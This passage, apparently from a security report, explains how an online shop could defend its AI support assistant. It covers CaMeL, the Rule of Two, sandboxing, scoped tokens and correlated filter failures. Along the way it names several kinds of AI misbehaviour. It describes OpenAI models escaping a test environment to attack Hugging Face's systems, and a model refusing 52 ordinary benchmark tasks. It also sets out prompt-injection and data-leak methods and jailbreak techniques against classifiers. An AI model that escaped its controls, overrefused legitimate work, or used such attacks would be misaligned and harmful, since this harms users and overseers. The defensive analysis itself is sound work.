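The policy checks reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by nearly half and prevented at most a handful of attacks, but AgentDojo contains few attacks that only the checks can stop. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needs an action that would not normally appear in a plan for the task, so it nearly always fails even with the checks off. The one successful attack on CaMeL in the table was an exception, because the task was to follow a file's instructions precisely and CaMeL wrote a plan that let the file choose any tool. The headphones request doesn't need such an unusual plan, because the normal one already contains a refund. A shop that turned the checks off based on this table would be vulnerable to that request.

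With only 16 tasks, the completion rates are also uncertain by about 19 to 27 percentage points in either direction. But *SecureClaw* (2026) also found a low completion rate for CaMeL when it ran an adapted version on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system, which lets the model keep choosing its next tool as results come in, completed 59, and few attacks on it succeeded.

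The results for FIDES show a similar trade-off on an older model, GPT-4o. An ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings but let 152 attacks through. With policy checks, it stopped every attack but completed only 42% of tasks. FIDES with the same checks also stopped every attack and completed 50%. For these counts, Costa and colleagues checked AgentDojo's verdicts by hand and discounted some attacks, including ones that changed the agent's text without changing its actions or leaking anything. Such attacks might still matter to an office that relies on the agent's summaries.

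The defences also use more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. If the shop now pays $100 a month for tokens, it should expect to pay about $280 with CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Running 17 tasks cost $5.40 in model calls, and adding a consistency check raised that to $11.57. Most of the $5.40 was spent on writing plans, because a plan has to cover everything that might appear on the screen.

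Newer models make the security figures harder to interpret. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo for groups of cooperating agents and found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any of these defences. They warn that this doesn't show immunity, because in large tests, attackers who adapted to their target succeeded against every frontier model. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. AgentDojo can still measure how much useful work a defence prevents, but its attacks are too weak to measure how much protection the defence adds to the best models.

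### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. The agent follows a program that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a branch. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low attack success rate because it holds however persuasive the text is. It requires the interpreter to track every value correctly and the designer to be right about which information is trusted.

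Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program assigns it a new value, so a program can reveal a secret through an assignment it skips. CaMeL also retries failed programs, and the retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit of information, so an attacker who can cause many retries can collect a secret bit by bit.

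Their remedy is a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked mathematical proof that the labels work as intended. The proof covers the interpreter that actually runs the agent. Randori is written in this language. It tests its plan on artificial data first, where mistakes reveal nothing, and uses the real data only when the plan works.

Randori cannot use the proof to check whether a document is truthful. In both successful attacks in the table, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori's plan contained an explicit permission, called an endorsement, to act on the untrusted file, so the payment went through. Without endorsements, the agent blocked the attack but completed fewer tasks (30 of 48 instead of 36 with one model, and 26 instead of 31 with another). According to Garby and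 colleagues, four independently built systems have trouble with the same few cases, and they take this as evidence of a limit on the whole approach. The same limit applies when a customer lies about a broken kettle, because no label shows whether the kettle works.

A badly written policy can also undo the protection. If the shop labels the whole returns case as trusted, including a comment box where customers can type, the refund tool will accept an order number from that box, because the interpreter enforces the policy as written. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI, but he is nervous about any design that requires users to think about security policies, because he finds them hard to write himself. The shop is better placed than an individual user, since one engineer can write the policy for all 200,000 customers and test it before launch.

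The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and planted an instruction in its database. A coordinating agent received a request to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. It got the data from a database agent and put a summary in its message to a notification agent. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request. It sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

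Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into a trusted instruction and a set of sealed values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool, and the values keep their labels when they reach the next agent. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against separately protected agents had crossed between agents in this way. The shop would face the same problem if it gave returns and payments to different agents. Passing on a case in a form with fixed fields for the order and the amount would be safer than using a written message, as long as the values keep their labels.

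### Tasks that need to read first

Costa and colleagues explain the lost tasks by distinguishing data-independent tasks from data-dependent ones. In a data-independent task, the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contains, as when an assistant summarises three emails and sends the summary to a named person. In a data-dependent task, the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads. For example, "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" could require almost any tool, depending on what is on the list. They classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks.

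The shop's version would be "deal with whatever the customer wants". No planner can write a useful program for this without reading the email, and a planner that reads the email is open to injection. But the shop can still automate part of the task by having a quarantined model sort each email into one of, say, eight types, such as damage, late delivery or a change of address. Each type has a fixed plan, and anything else goes to an employee. An attacker can still get an email sorted into the wrong type, so each plan has to be safe for any customer to trigger. The shop also loses the flexibility that made a language model attractive, since an email that combines a complaint, a question and a change of address fits none of the types.

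Stronger models reduce some of the losses. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the two strongest. CaMeL's planner has to write code for results it has not seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to give it a description of each tool's output format. Better models and documentation help the planner avoid mistakes in this code, but they do not help when a task requires the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted document, which a strict policy should block however capable the model is.

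### The Rule of Two and human approval

A small company may want a quick way to tell whether an agent needs any of this. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

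An agent that needs all three should not work without a human's approval or some other reliable check. Meta's example is a bot that reads incoming email, has access to the user's whole inbox and can send messages. An instruction hidden in spam could make it forward private messages to a stranger. The user can prevent this by letting the bot read email only from trustworthy senders, keeping private data away from it, or approving each message to a new recipient.

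The shop's assistant has all three properties, since it reads customers' emails, looks up orders and pays refunds. The shop cannot stop it from reading strangers' emails, so it has to limit what the assistant can access or do. Removing the order lookup alone would not be enough, because the payment system is also sensitive. If the assistant can see only the current customer's orders and can only propose refunds, it comes much closer to meeting the rule.

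The rule is easy to apply but coarse, because it treats a $5 refund and a $5 million transfer as the same kind of action. Meta says following it is not enough to protect against other risks, such as ordinary mistakes, excessive privileges and false statements in the agent's replies. Meta supports the rule with hypothetical examples and no measurements, so the rule is better for spotting a dangerous combination early than for showing that a design is safe.

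Most of these designs send difficult cases to a person. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend mandatory approval at decision points, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and ways to reverse actions. Approval can stop a false claim that has all the right labels, because an employee can ask for a photograph or notice that a customer's kettles keep breaking. But people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues add that attackers can manipulate the reviewers directly. Experts make mistakes too. Willison gives the example of the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

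In the earlier refund tree, an approval check was assumed to cut the chance of an injected request getting past the shop's controls from 0.5 to 0.05, which lowered the total probability of a fraudulent refund from 0.235 to 0.114. If tired employees cut that chance only to 0.25, the total is 1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.25)(1 − 0.1), or about 0.168, so the shop gets a little over half the benefit from the same number of reviews.

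It is therefore better to ask for fewer approvals and make each one easier to judge. If the shop receives 300 refund requests a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes ten hours. Suppose the shop automatically pays claims under $50 from customers who have made no other claim that year, leaving 45 requests to review. Those take an hour and a half. The approval screen should show the order, the price and the customer's past claims directly from the shop's records. A summary by the model is a poor basis for approval because the hidden instruction may have shaped it.

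Attackers will learn to stay under $50, so the automatic refunds also need a combined limit. The shop could cap them at $10,000 a day, after which every refund waits for an employee. Staff would then have time to notice an attack long before losses approached the $20 million estimated earlier.

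## Isolating components so that one compromise stays small

The $10,000 daily cap on automatic refunds protects the shop only if an attacker cannot reach the code that enforces it. Malware like that in the LiteLLM packages would run with the same access as the assistant's own code and could skip any check in that code. The shop therefore also has to arrange the rest of the system so that an attacker who controls the whole assistant can reach very little else.

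Much of this work concerns the harness, the software around the model. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, says harnesses coordinate how models receive tasks, how their outputs are verified and how several models work together. It also says a well-engineered harness can matter as much to a system's capability as the model does. The harness can matter as much to how far a compromise spreads, so two organisations running the same model could suffer very different amounts of damage. *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announces guidance on how harnesses affect security and operational risk, and iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency urges organisations to put controls in the harness.

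The UK's NCSC gave more practical detail in interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC says agents should always run in sandboxes and organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs. The advice is mainly for builders of highly autonomous agents, so a shop whose assistant follows a few fixed plans won't need all of it.

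### Processes, containers and virtual machines

An operating system gives each running program, or process, its own memory, which other programs cannot normally read. This is a weak boundary by itself because processes under the same user account can usually open the same files. If the assistant and the refund tool share an account, malware in the assistant can read the refund tool's password file.

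A container gives a group of processes its own view of the machine's files, network settings and running programs. The password file does not exist in the assistant's container, so the malware cannot open it. But containers on one machine normally share a kernel, the central part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in the kernel may let a program leave its container and reach all the others.

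A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the real machine among the virtual ones. An attacker who breaks the kernel inside one virtual machine still has to find a way past the hypervisor, which usually offers fewer operations to attack than a kernel does.

| Boundary | What neighbours still share | What an attacker needs to cross it |
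|---|---|---|
| Separate processes | Kernel, network and usually files | Often nothing more than the same user account |
| Containers | Kernel | A kernel flaw or a careless setting |
| Virtual machines | Hypervisor and hardware | A flaw in the hypervisor or its virtual devices |
| Separate computers | Any network that connects them | A permitted connection, plus a flaw or a stolen credential at the other end |

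The NCSC's advice describes a similar scale, from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to one on dedicated hardware. It also recommends several layers, because an agent may find a flaw or a bad setting in any one of them.

The shop's most exposed program is probably the one that decodes customers' photographs, because it processes complicated files from strangers. The shop can run it in a virtual machine that has no credentials or network connection and returns only a plain grid of pixels. The shop could also give every support case a fresh virtual machine and delete it afterwards. If a case arrives every minute, lasts ten minutes and needs 256 megabytes of memory, ten machines run at once and use only about 2.5 gigabytes. A service with a million such cases a day would need about 1.8 terabytes.

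### Closing the network by default

A sandbox with an open internet connection protects little beyond the machine it runs on. The NCSC recommends denying network access by default where possible. A firewall then blocks every connection except those to an allowlist of permitted destinations. The firewall has to run outside the sandbox, or an attacker inside could switch it off.

The shop's assistant needs four exceptions, all for the shop's own systems: the model server, the order service, the refund service and a mail gateway that sends only to the address on the customer's account. If the LiteLLM malware got into this sandbox, it could still search for passwords, but it could not connect directly to the attackers' server.

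An allowlist limits where data goes but not what the data contains. If a permitted website accepts uploads from anybody, malware can leave stolen records there for the attacker to collect. When an allowlist is too coarse, the NCSC suggests a proxy, an intermediary that interprets traffic for the service in use and can hold unusual requests for manual approval. A proxy could let the assistant read a kettle manufacturer's repair pages but stop it from submitting a form there.

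The NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to a locally hosted model with no external network. The shop can run its assistant at the strictest level because it hosts an open-weight model on its own servers. A company that rents a model through an API has to keep at least one outside connection open, and that connection carries its customers' messages all day.

### Separate zones

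*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC also advises organisations to separate agent execution, inference (running the model) and supporting infrastructure. At the shop, the execution zone holds the assistant code, which handles strangers' emails and keeps no lasting secrets. The model-serving zone holds the weights and the model server. It accepts prompts and returns text, and nothing in the execution zone can write to the weights. The support zone holds the logs, approved copies of software packages and the service that issues credentials. The order database and the refund service stay outside all three zones, with the shop's other business systems.

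A compromise would do more damage in some of these zones than in others. An attacker who takes over the model server can read every customer's prompt as it arrives and write every reply, so the server needs more protection than any single support case. But the server has no key to the order database, so the attacker cannot use it to fetch the records of customers who haven't written in.

A hypothetical case from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners shows why logs belong in a separate zone. An organisation gives an update agent broad permission to write files so that it can install security patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If the agent could add log entries but not delete them, it could not clean up the logs, however reasonable the request seemed. The NCSC also recommends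 logs that nobody can alter, where possible, so that investigators can trust them.

### One identity per agent

A service on the other side of a boundary must be able to identify the program calling it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations never change them, share them between agents or protect them poorly. The NCSC advises giving every agent its own identity, distinct from those of human users and individual systems.

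Suppose the shop adds a second agent to deal with couriers and lets it use the assistant's key. The order service can no longer tell them apart, so each has the permissions of both. The shop cannot tell from the logs which of them read a customer's address, and it cannot revoke one agent's access without cutting off the other.

A separate identity doesn't limit the damage if the agent's credentials open everything. The NCSC counts API keys, authenticated sessions and similar credentials as part of an agent's blast radius, and says they should have the shortest viable lifetime. One way to do this is with a token, a signed digital pass. For the broken kettle, the steps would be:

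1. The customer logs in and opens a returns case for the order.
2. The token service verifies the login and signs a token that lists the assistant, the customer, the permitted actions and an expiry time ten minutes away.
3. The assistant attaches the token to each request.
4. The order service checks the signature, the expiry time and the owner of the order every time, and refuses the request if anything is wrong.

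The token service has to verify the login itself. If it issued a token for any customer the assistant named, an attacker in control of the assistant could request 200,000 tokens. The service also becomes a target, because whoever takes it over can sign any token. But it is a short program that does one thing, so an engineer can inspect it far more thoroughly than they could inspect the assistant.

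The NCSC also mentions using a proxy to add the credential after the request leaves the sandbox. An attacker inside the sandbox can still misuse the credential, but cannot copy it for later use elsewhere.

### Two designs after a takeover

In the simpler design, the assistant holds one standing key to the whole order database and the refund service. In the stricter design, each case has its own sandbox and a token limited to the current customer. An attacker who takes over the assistant can reach 200,000 customer records with the standing key, but only one with the token.

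The figure of one depends on the separate sandboxes as well as on the token. If one long-running process handled every case, it would hold all the current tokens at once and receive new ones as customers arrived. Assuming that every case comes from a different customer, an attacker who could read that process's memory would reach:

customers exposed = cases per minute × (token lifetime + minutes in control)

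If the system handles one case a minute and each token lasts ten minutes, a takeover exposes ten customers immediately and 1,450 after a day. The table also shows the possible refunds, assuming the refund service limits them to $100 per customer.

| Design | Records exposed at once | Records after a day | Refunds in a day | Refunds with a $10,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing key | 200,000 | 200,000 | $20 million | $10,000 |
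| Tokens, one shared process | 10 | 1,450 | $145,000 | $10,000 |
| Tokens, one sandbox per case | 1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |

A daily refund cap is well worth adding for a shop that cannot yet replace its standing key, because it cuts the possible loss in a day by a factor of 2,000. It does not protect privacy, since an attacker can read records without requesting a refund. A cap on lookups would help with that. If the order service limited the assistant to 3,000 customer lookups a day, copying all the records would take 67 days.

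Token lifetime matters most after the shop has removed the attacker from the server. A copied standing key keeps working until somebody changes it. If that takes 30 days, the attacker can collect $10,000 a day, or $300,000 in total. A copied token expires within ten minutes. While the attacker is still on the server, a shorter lifetime makes little difference. Halving it to five minutes would reduce the number of exposed customers only from 1,450 to 1,445.

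The last row of the table also assumes that the attacker got in through a single case. A malicious package in the template for the shop's sandboxes would be in every one of them, and would have access to the data of 1,440 customers a day. The closed network would then be the main obstacle to getting that data out.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI announced changes to the design of its research systems:

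- More isolated sandboxes for work that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model. This covers software that an attacker could compromise through the model outputs it processes.
- Network controls that should prevent the compromise of one workload or supporting service from giving access, by itself, to the internet or to other internal networks.
- Continuous testing, in which OpenAI's own models simulate attacks on these boundaries.

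OpenAI also restricted access to model weights and required monitoring of models' written reasoning for much of this work. To make these changes, OpenAI paused a type of training on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. This strongly supports the Australian view that the harness matters. But even a rare attack can do great damage if nothing contains it, and the NCSC warns against relying only on safeguards built into models. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, gives the same warning to organisations that test agents' hacking abilities.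 It tells them to limit permissions, use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and test their emergency shutdown. It does not cover live systems such as the shop's assistant.

### An old failure or a new threat

Security specialists disagree about how new the incident was. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a classic isolation failure. OpenAI had separated the agents from one another, but all of them could reach a shared service with network access. Horatau points out that designers of modern web browsers assume somebody will eventually break the sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring. He argues that OpenAI did not make that assumption. On this view, much of what looks like a model's capability results from the model and a badly designed environment together.

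Several experts who spoke to Stokel-Walker (2026) for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* shared part of this view. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the models did not appear to have been well sandboxed or well monitored. Joshua Saxe, a founder of Abundant Security, thought OpenAI should have found a way to disconnect the test from the outside world, but said he didn't know the details of its setup. Saxe still expected people to look back on the incident as a turning point. Companies had run such tests for years, but the models were now capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

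Others put more weight on the attacker. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the incident the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system designing and carrying out such an attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called it unprecedented, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said the testing demonstrated advanced AI-enabled techniques for exploiting systems. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, took a middle position in Stokel-Walker's article. He saw no wholly new method of hacking, but was struck by the agent's ability to combine several weaknesses and keep going.

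These positions are largely compatible, because Horatau explains why the containment failed while Saxe describes what it had to contain. It is less clear whether a sandbox built to the best existing standards would hold such a model. OpenAI's new controls follow the traditional approach, which suggests that the company expects it to work, but its announcement includes no results from attacks on the rebuilt environment. OpenAI had also tested the old sandbox before the incident, so a successful test of the new one would be only weak evidence that it is secure.

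The design rules are old but probably leave less room for mistakes now. A human intruder might never find a forgotten connection, but a persistent agent can try thousands of possibilities. The shop's own model is unlikely to attempt anything similar. But OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and outsiders could use them to look for gaps in the shop's defences.

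The label can also affect how quickly an organisation reacts. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, examined a separate OpenAI incident that affected the government agency Services Australia. Officials were unsure whether the incident was novel, so the government did not consider the wider policy questions early on.

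### Lost function

Strict isolation prevents useful work as well as attacks. If a manufacturer recalls a kettle, the shop may want the assistant to write to everyone who bought one, but an assistant whose token covers only one customer cannot look up the other buyers. For this task, the shop needs a separate program with its own identity, permission to search orders by product and no access to refunds.

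Slow conversations cause a similar problem. A customer may send the photograph a day after opening the case, when the token has expired. The shop can ask the customer to log in again, which some will find annoying, or let the assistant renew its own tokens. Unlimited renewal would make a ten-minute token almost equivalent to a permanent key, so the token service should renew tokens only for open cases and stop after, say, a week.

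Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC's view that agents are most likely to bring benefits in repetitive, well-understood and low-risk tasks. A designer can work out in advance which connections such tasks need, so isolation hinders them least, while it hinders an agent doing open-ended research much more.

### Services that every sandbox needs

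Even a well-isolated sandbox needs a few shared services, such as a clock, network address lookup, a source of software and somewhere to send logs. Each shared service is a possible path between sandboxes, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to share as few mechanisms as possible. If two sandboxes can both read and write one file store, they can exchange messages through it even when a firewall blocks all direct traffic between them.

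Such links are easy to overlook. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* describes an Australian document on the control systems of power stations and water plants. The document lists shared dependencies that can undermine the separation between networks even when operators believe they have separated them properly, including storage, user directories, address lookup, digital certificates and time synchronisation. The online shop's sandboxes could easily share most of the same services.

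The shop can remove some of these links and narrow others. The NCSC suggests loading tools and information in advance for particularly high-risk work, so that the sandbox can run disconnected. The shop can do this with software packages, so that its sandboxes need no package service while they run. Logs can travel one way. Fixed address entries can replace a general lookup service, which attackers could otherwise use to smuggle data out in the names they look up. Each replacement creates some work. Preloaded packages go out of date, for example, so somebody has to rebuild the template whenever a security fix comes out.

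### Keeping the exception lists correct

An allowlist can become outdated when a payment company changes its address and refunds stop, or when the shop drops a supplier and forgets to delete the entry. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that incomplete or outdated lists may give agents more access than the designer intended. A forgotten entry is especially dangerous if the supplier's web address lapses, because the next owner can receive anything the sandbox sends there.

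When an entry is missing, people complain and someone fixes it quickly, often by allowing more than necessary. Nobody complains about excess entries, so the list tends to grow unless somebody is responsible for shortening it. The shop can record an owner, a reason and an expiry date for each exception, but forgetting to renew one will then interrupt the service. The shop can review its four exceptions in a few minutes, but a company with 400 would spend more than 33 hours on every review at five minutes each.

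## How layers combine and why they fail together

The usual argument for defence in depth is that a forgotten entry on an allowlist does less harm if another control still stands between the attacker and the refunds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "independent and overlapping" layers and compares the approach to disease prevention, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes but together cut infections substantially. Much of the benefit depends on the layers being independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that security researchers routinely recommended stacking safeguards around language models without measuring whether any two safeguards fail on different inputs.

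### The arithmetic of two filters

Suppose the shop puts two filters in front of the assistant. Each misses 10% of malicious emails, and either can block an email by itself. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. The attack trees earlier relied on the same assumption when they multiplied probabilities. If the misses are correlated, the joint miss rate for two filters with the same individual rate p is

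p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both filters miss exactly the same emails. With ρ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second filter then catches only 45% of the attacks that got past the first, instead of 90%.

| Filters | Attacks that get through | At least one success in 100 attempts | Attempts for an even chance of success |
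|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | Over 99.9% | 7 |
| Two, ρ = 0.5 | 5.5% | Over 99% | 13 |
| Two, independent | 1% | About 63% | 69 |

Even the independent pair will probably fail against somebody who sends 100 different emails. The table also overstates the filters' protection because it treats the attempts as independent, when an attacker can learn from each refusal. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 study in which researchers defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. If the shop's attacker can tell which filter blocked an email, and can combine what works against each, beating them separately takes about 10 + 10 = 20 attempts on average, compared with 100 for an independent pair. The shop should therefore send the same reply whichever filter blocks an email.

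Correlation also affects which filter is worth adding. Suppose the shop already has a filter that misses 10%. Adding a second that also misses 10%, with ρ = 0.5, lowers the joint miss rate to 5.5%. Adding one that misses 30% but fails independently lowers it to 3%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) likewise argues that safety research should often favour techniques whose failures are less correlated with those of existing techniques, even if the new ones fail more often.

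A second filter stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless emails, because an email gets through only if both filters accept it. If each filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless emails and their errors are independent, together they block nearly 4%. Filters that make the same mistakes block fewer harmless emails, but they also stop fewer attacks.

### Why filters miss the same attacks

Two filters can tend to miss the same attacks even if they have nothing in common, because some attacks are hard for any filter to recognise. Suppose one malicious email in ten is hard, and each filter misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the others, or 10% overall. Even if the filters err independently on each email, both miss 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25% of attacks, more than three times the 1% that comes from multiplying their overall miss rates. This argument comes from older research on independently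 written programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses it to explain why a system that writes code and a system that checks it can overlook the same flaw.

It's not clear how much of the correlation between real filters arises because some harmful requests are harder to stop than others. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, controlling for how easily each request got past the model with no safeguard removed 71% of the correlation between most safeguards. On a second model, it removed 34%.

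Layers can also fail together because they have shared origins. Ghanem notes that two controls may share training data, a base model, a vendor or the surrounding software. Two companies with separate managers and budgets meet the usual standard for independent checking, even if both license the same model. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) adds that even models from different sources may share training data or evaluation methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so the same may be true of better filters.

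Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The study treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but those people disagreed on many items, so some of these errors are debatable. The task also did not involve attacks.

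Layers can also fail together because of something outside the filters, such as a shared administrator account. Suppose two controls each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently, so the chance of both failing is 0.01%. If one administrator account can switch off both, and an attacker has a 0.5% chance of stealing it, the total rises to about 0.51%, roughly 50 times higher. Adding a third filter under the same account would hardly change that figure. ANSSI's *Information System Security Architecture* (2025) calls for barriers that are "controlled, complementary, independent, and monitored", and for keeping administrative work apart from live systems. The shop would need at least two accounts, held by different people.

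A shared service can have the same effect. Suppose both filters run on one model server, and a programmer has set them to let emails through when the server doesn't respond, so that customers aren't kept waiting. An attacker who overloads the server then disables both filters at once. The shop can instead accept the delay and hold emails until the server recovers, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. The shared service in OpenAI's July 2026 incident was a related weakness.

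### Controls that enforce and controls that estimate

A filter estimates whether an email looks malicious. Other controls enforce a rule on the action the email leads to, regardless of how the email looks. For example, the refund service can block a second refund for the same order or a refund larger than the order cost. An attacker can reword an email until a filter misjudges it, but rewording does not change what the order cost. CaMeL's interpreter is also a control of this kind.

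The guaranteed limit on losses should come from the controls that enforce rules. Suppose an attacker with one $38 order sends 100 malicious emails, each asking for $100. Two filters with ρ = 0.5 let through five or six on average, for an expected loss of $550. With the two refund rules in place, the attacker gets at most $38, even if the filters miss all 100 emails. The filters are still useful because they make that loss less frequent and alert staff to the attempts.

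As with CaMeL, this guarantee covers only the rules the designer wrote, and it holds only if every refund passes through the check.

A program can always give the same answer to the same input without enforcing anything of this kind. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a layer of 174 text patterns that checks each action an agent proposes. An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, so this layer also relies on an action's appearance. But it works very differently from a language model, and Yang measured how much that difference helps on 560 actions that the controls should have blocked.

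| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second row corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43, close to the example above. Using different vendors did not solve the problem. A DeepSeek model's errors were about as correlated with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic models as the Anthropic models' errors were with one another.

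The first row is encouraging, but Yang does not claim to have proved that the layers are independent, and the test did not include attackers who adapted to the controls. The patterns also missed 52.9% of the actions in a set covering cloud services and related systems, which they were not designed for. On commands collected by another team, every layer missed most cases, and pairing patterns with a model gave only about half the benefit that full independence would have given.

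Ghanem points out that human approval also stops being an independent check when the person reads a machine's verdict before forming a view. The shop's approval screen should therefore hide the filters' scores until the employee has decided.

### Safety filters under test

Some harms involve no action that a rule could check. If a user tries to get a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon, the answer itself is the harm, so the defence has to rely mostly on filters. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the most thoroughly tested systems of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed one filter on what users write and another on what the model answers, and trained both on artificial examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

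In one test, 405 people were invited to attack a prototype of a protected AI model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. The human test and the acceptable refusal rate therefore come from different versions of the system.

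The test also exposed a fault in the software around the filters. For a time, users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer as harmful. Even a perfect filter wouldn't have fixed this, because the fault was in the code that was supposed to act on the flag.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could scatter a harmful request across an innocent-looking text, or have the model answer in a code that makes sense only to someone who has seen the question. Two filters that each check only half the conversation can easily miss these attacks, so the successor system reads the answer together with the question. The researchers compared four designs by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", which they defined as attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

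| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a filter combined with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

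A probe is a simple formula that classifies a conversation using numbers the protected model computes as it writes. Because the model already produces these numbers, the probe needs almost no extra computation. It checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, where a separate filter also scores the conversation and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% in computation.

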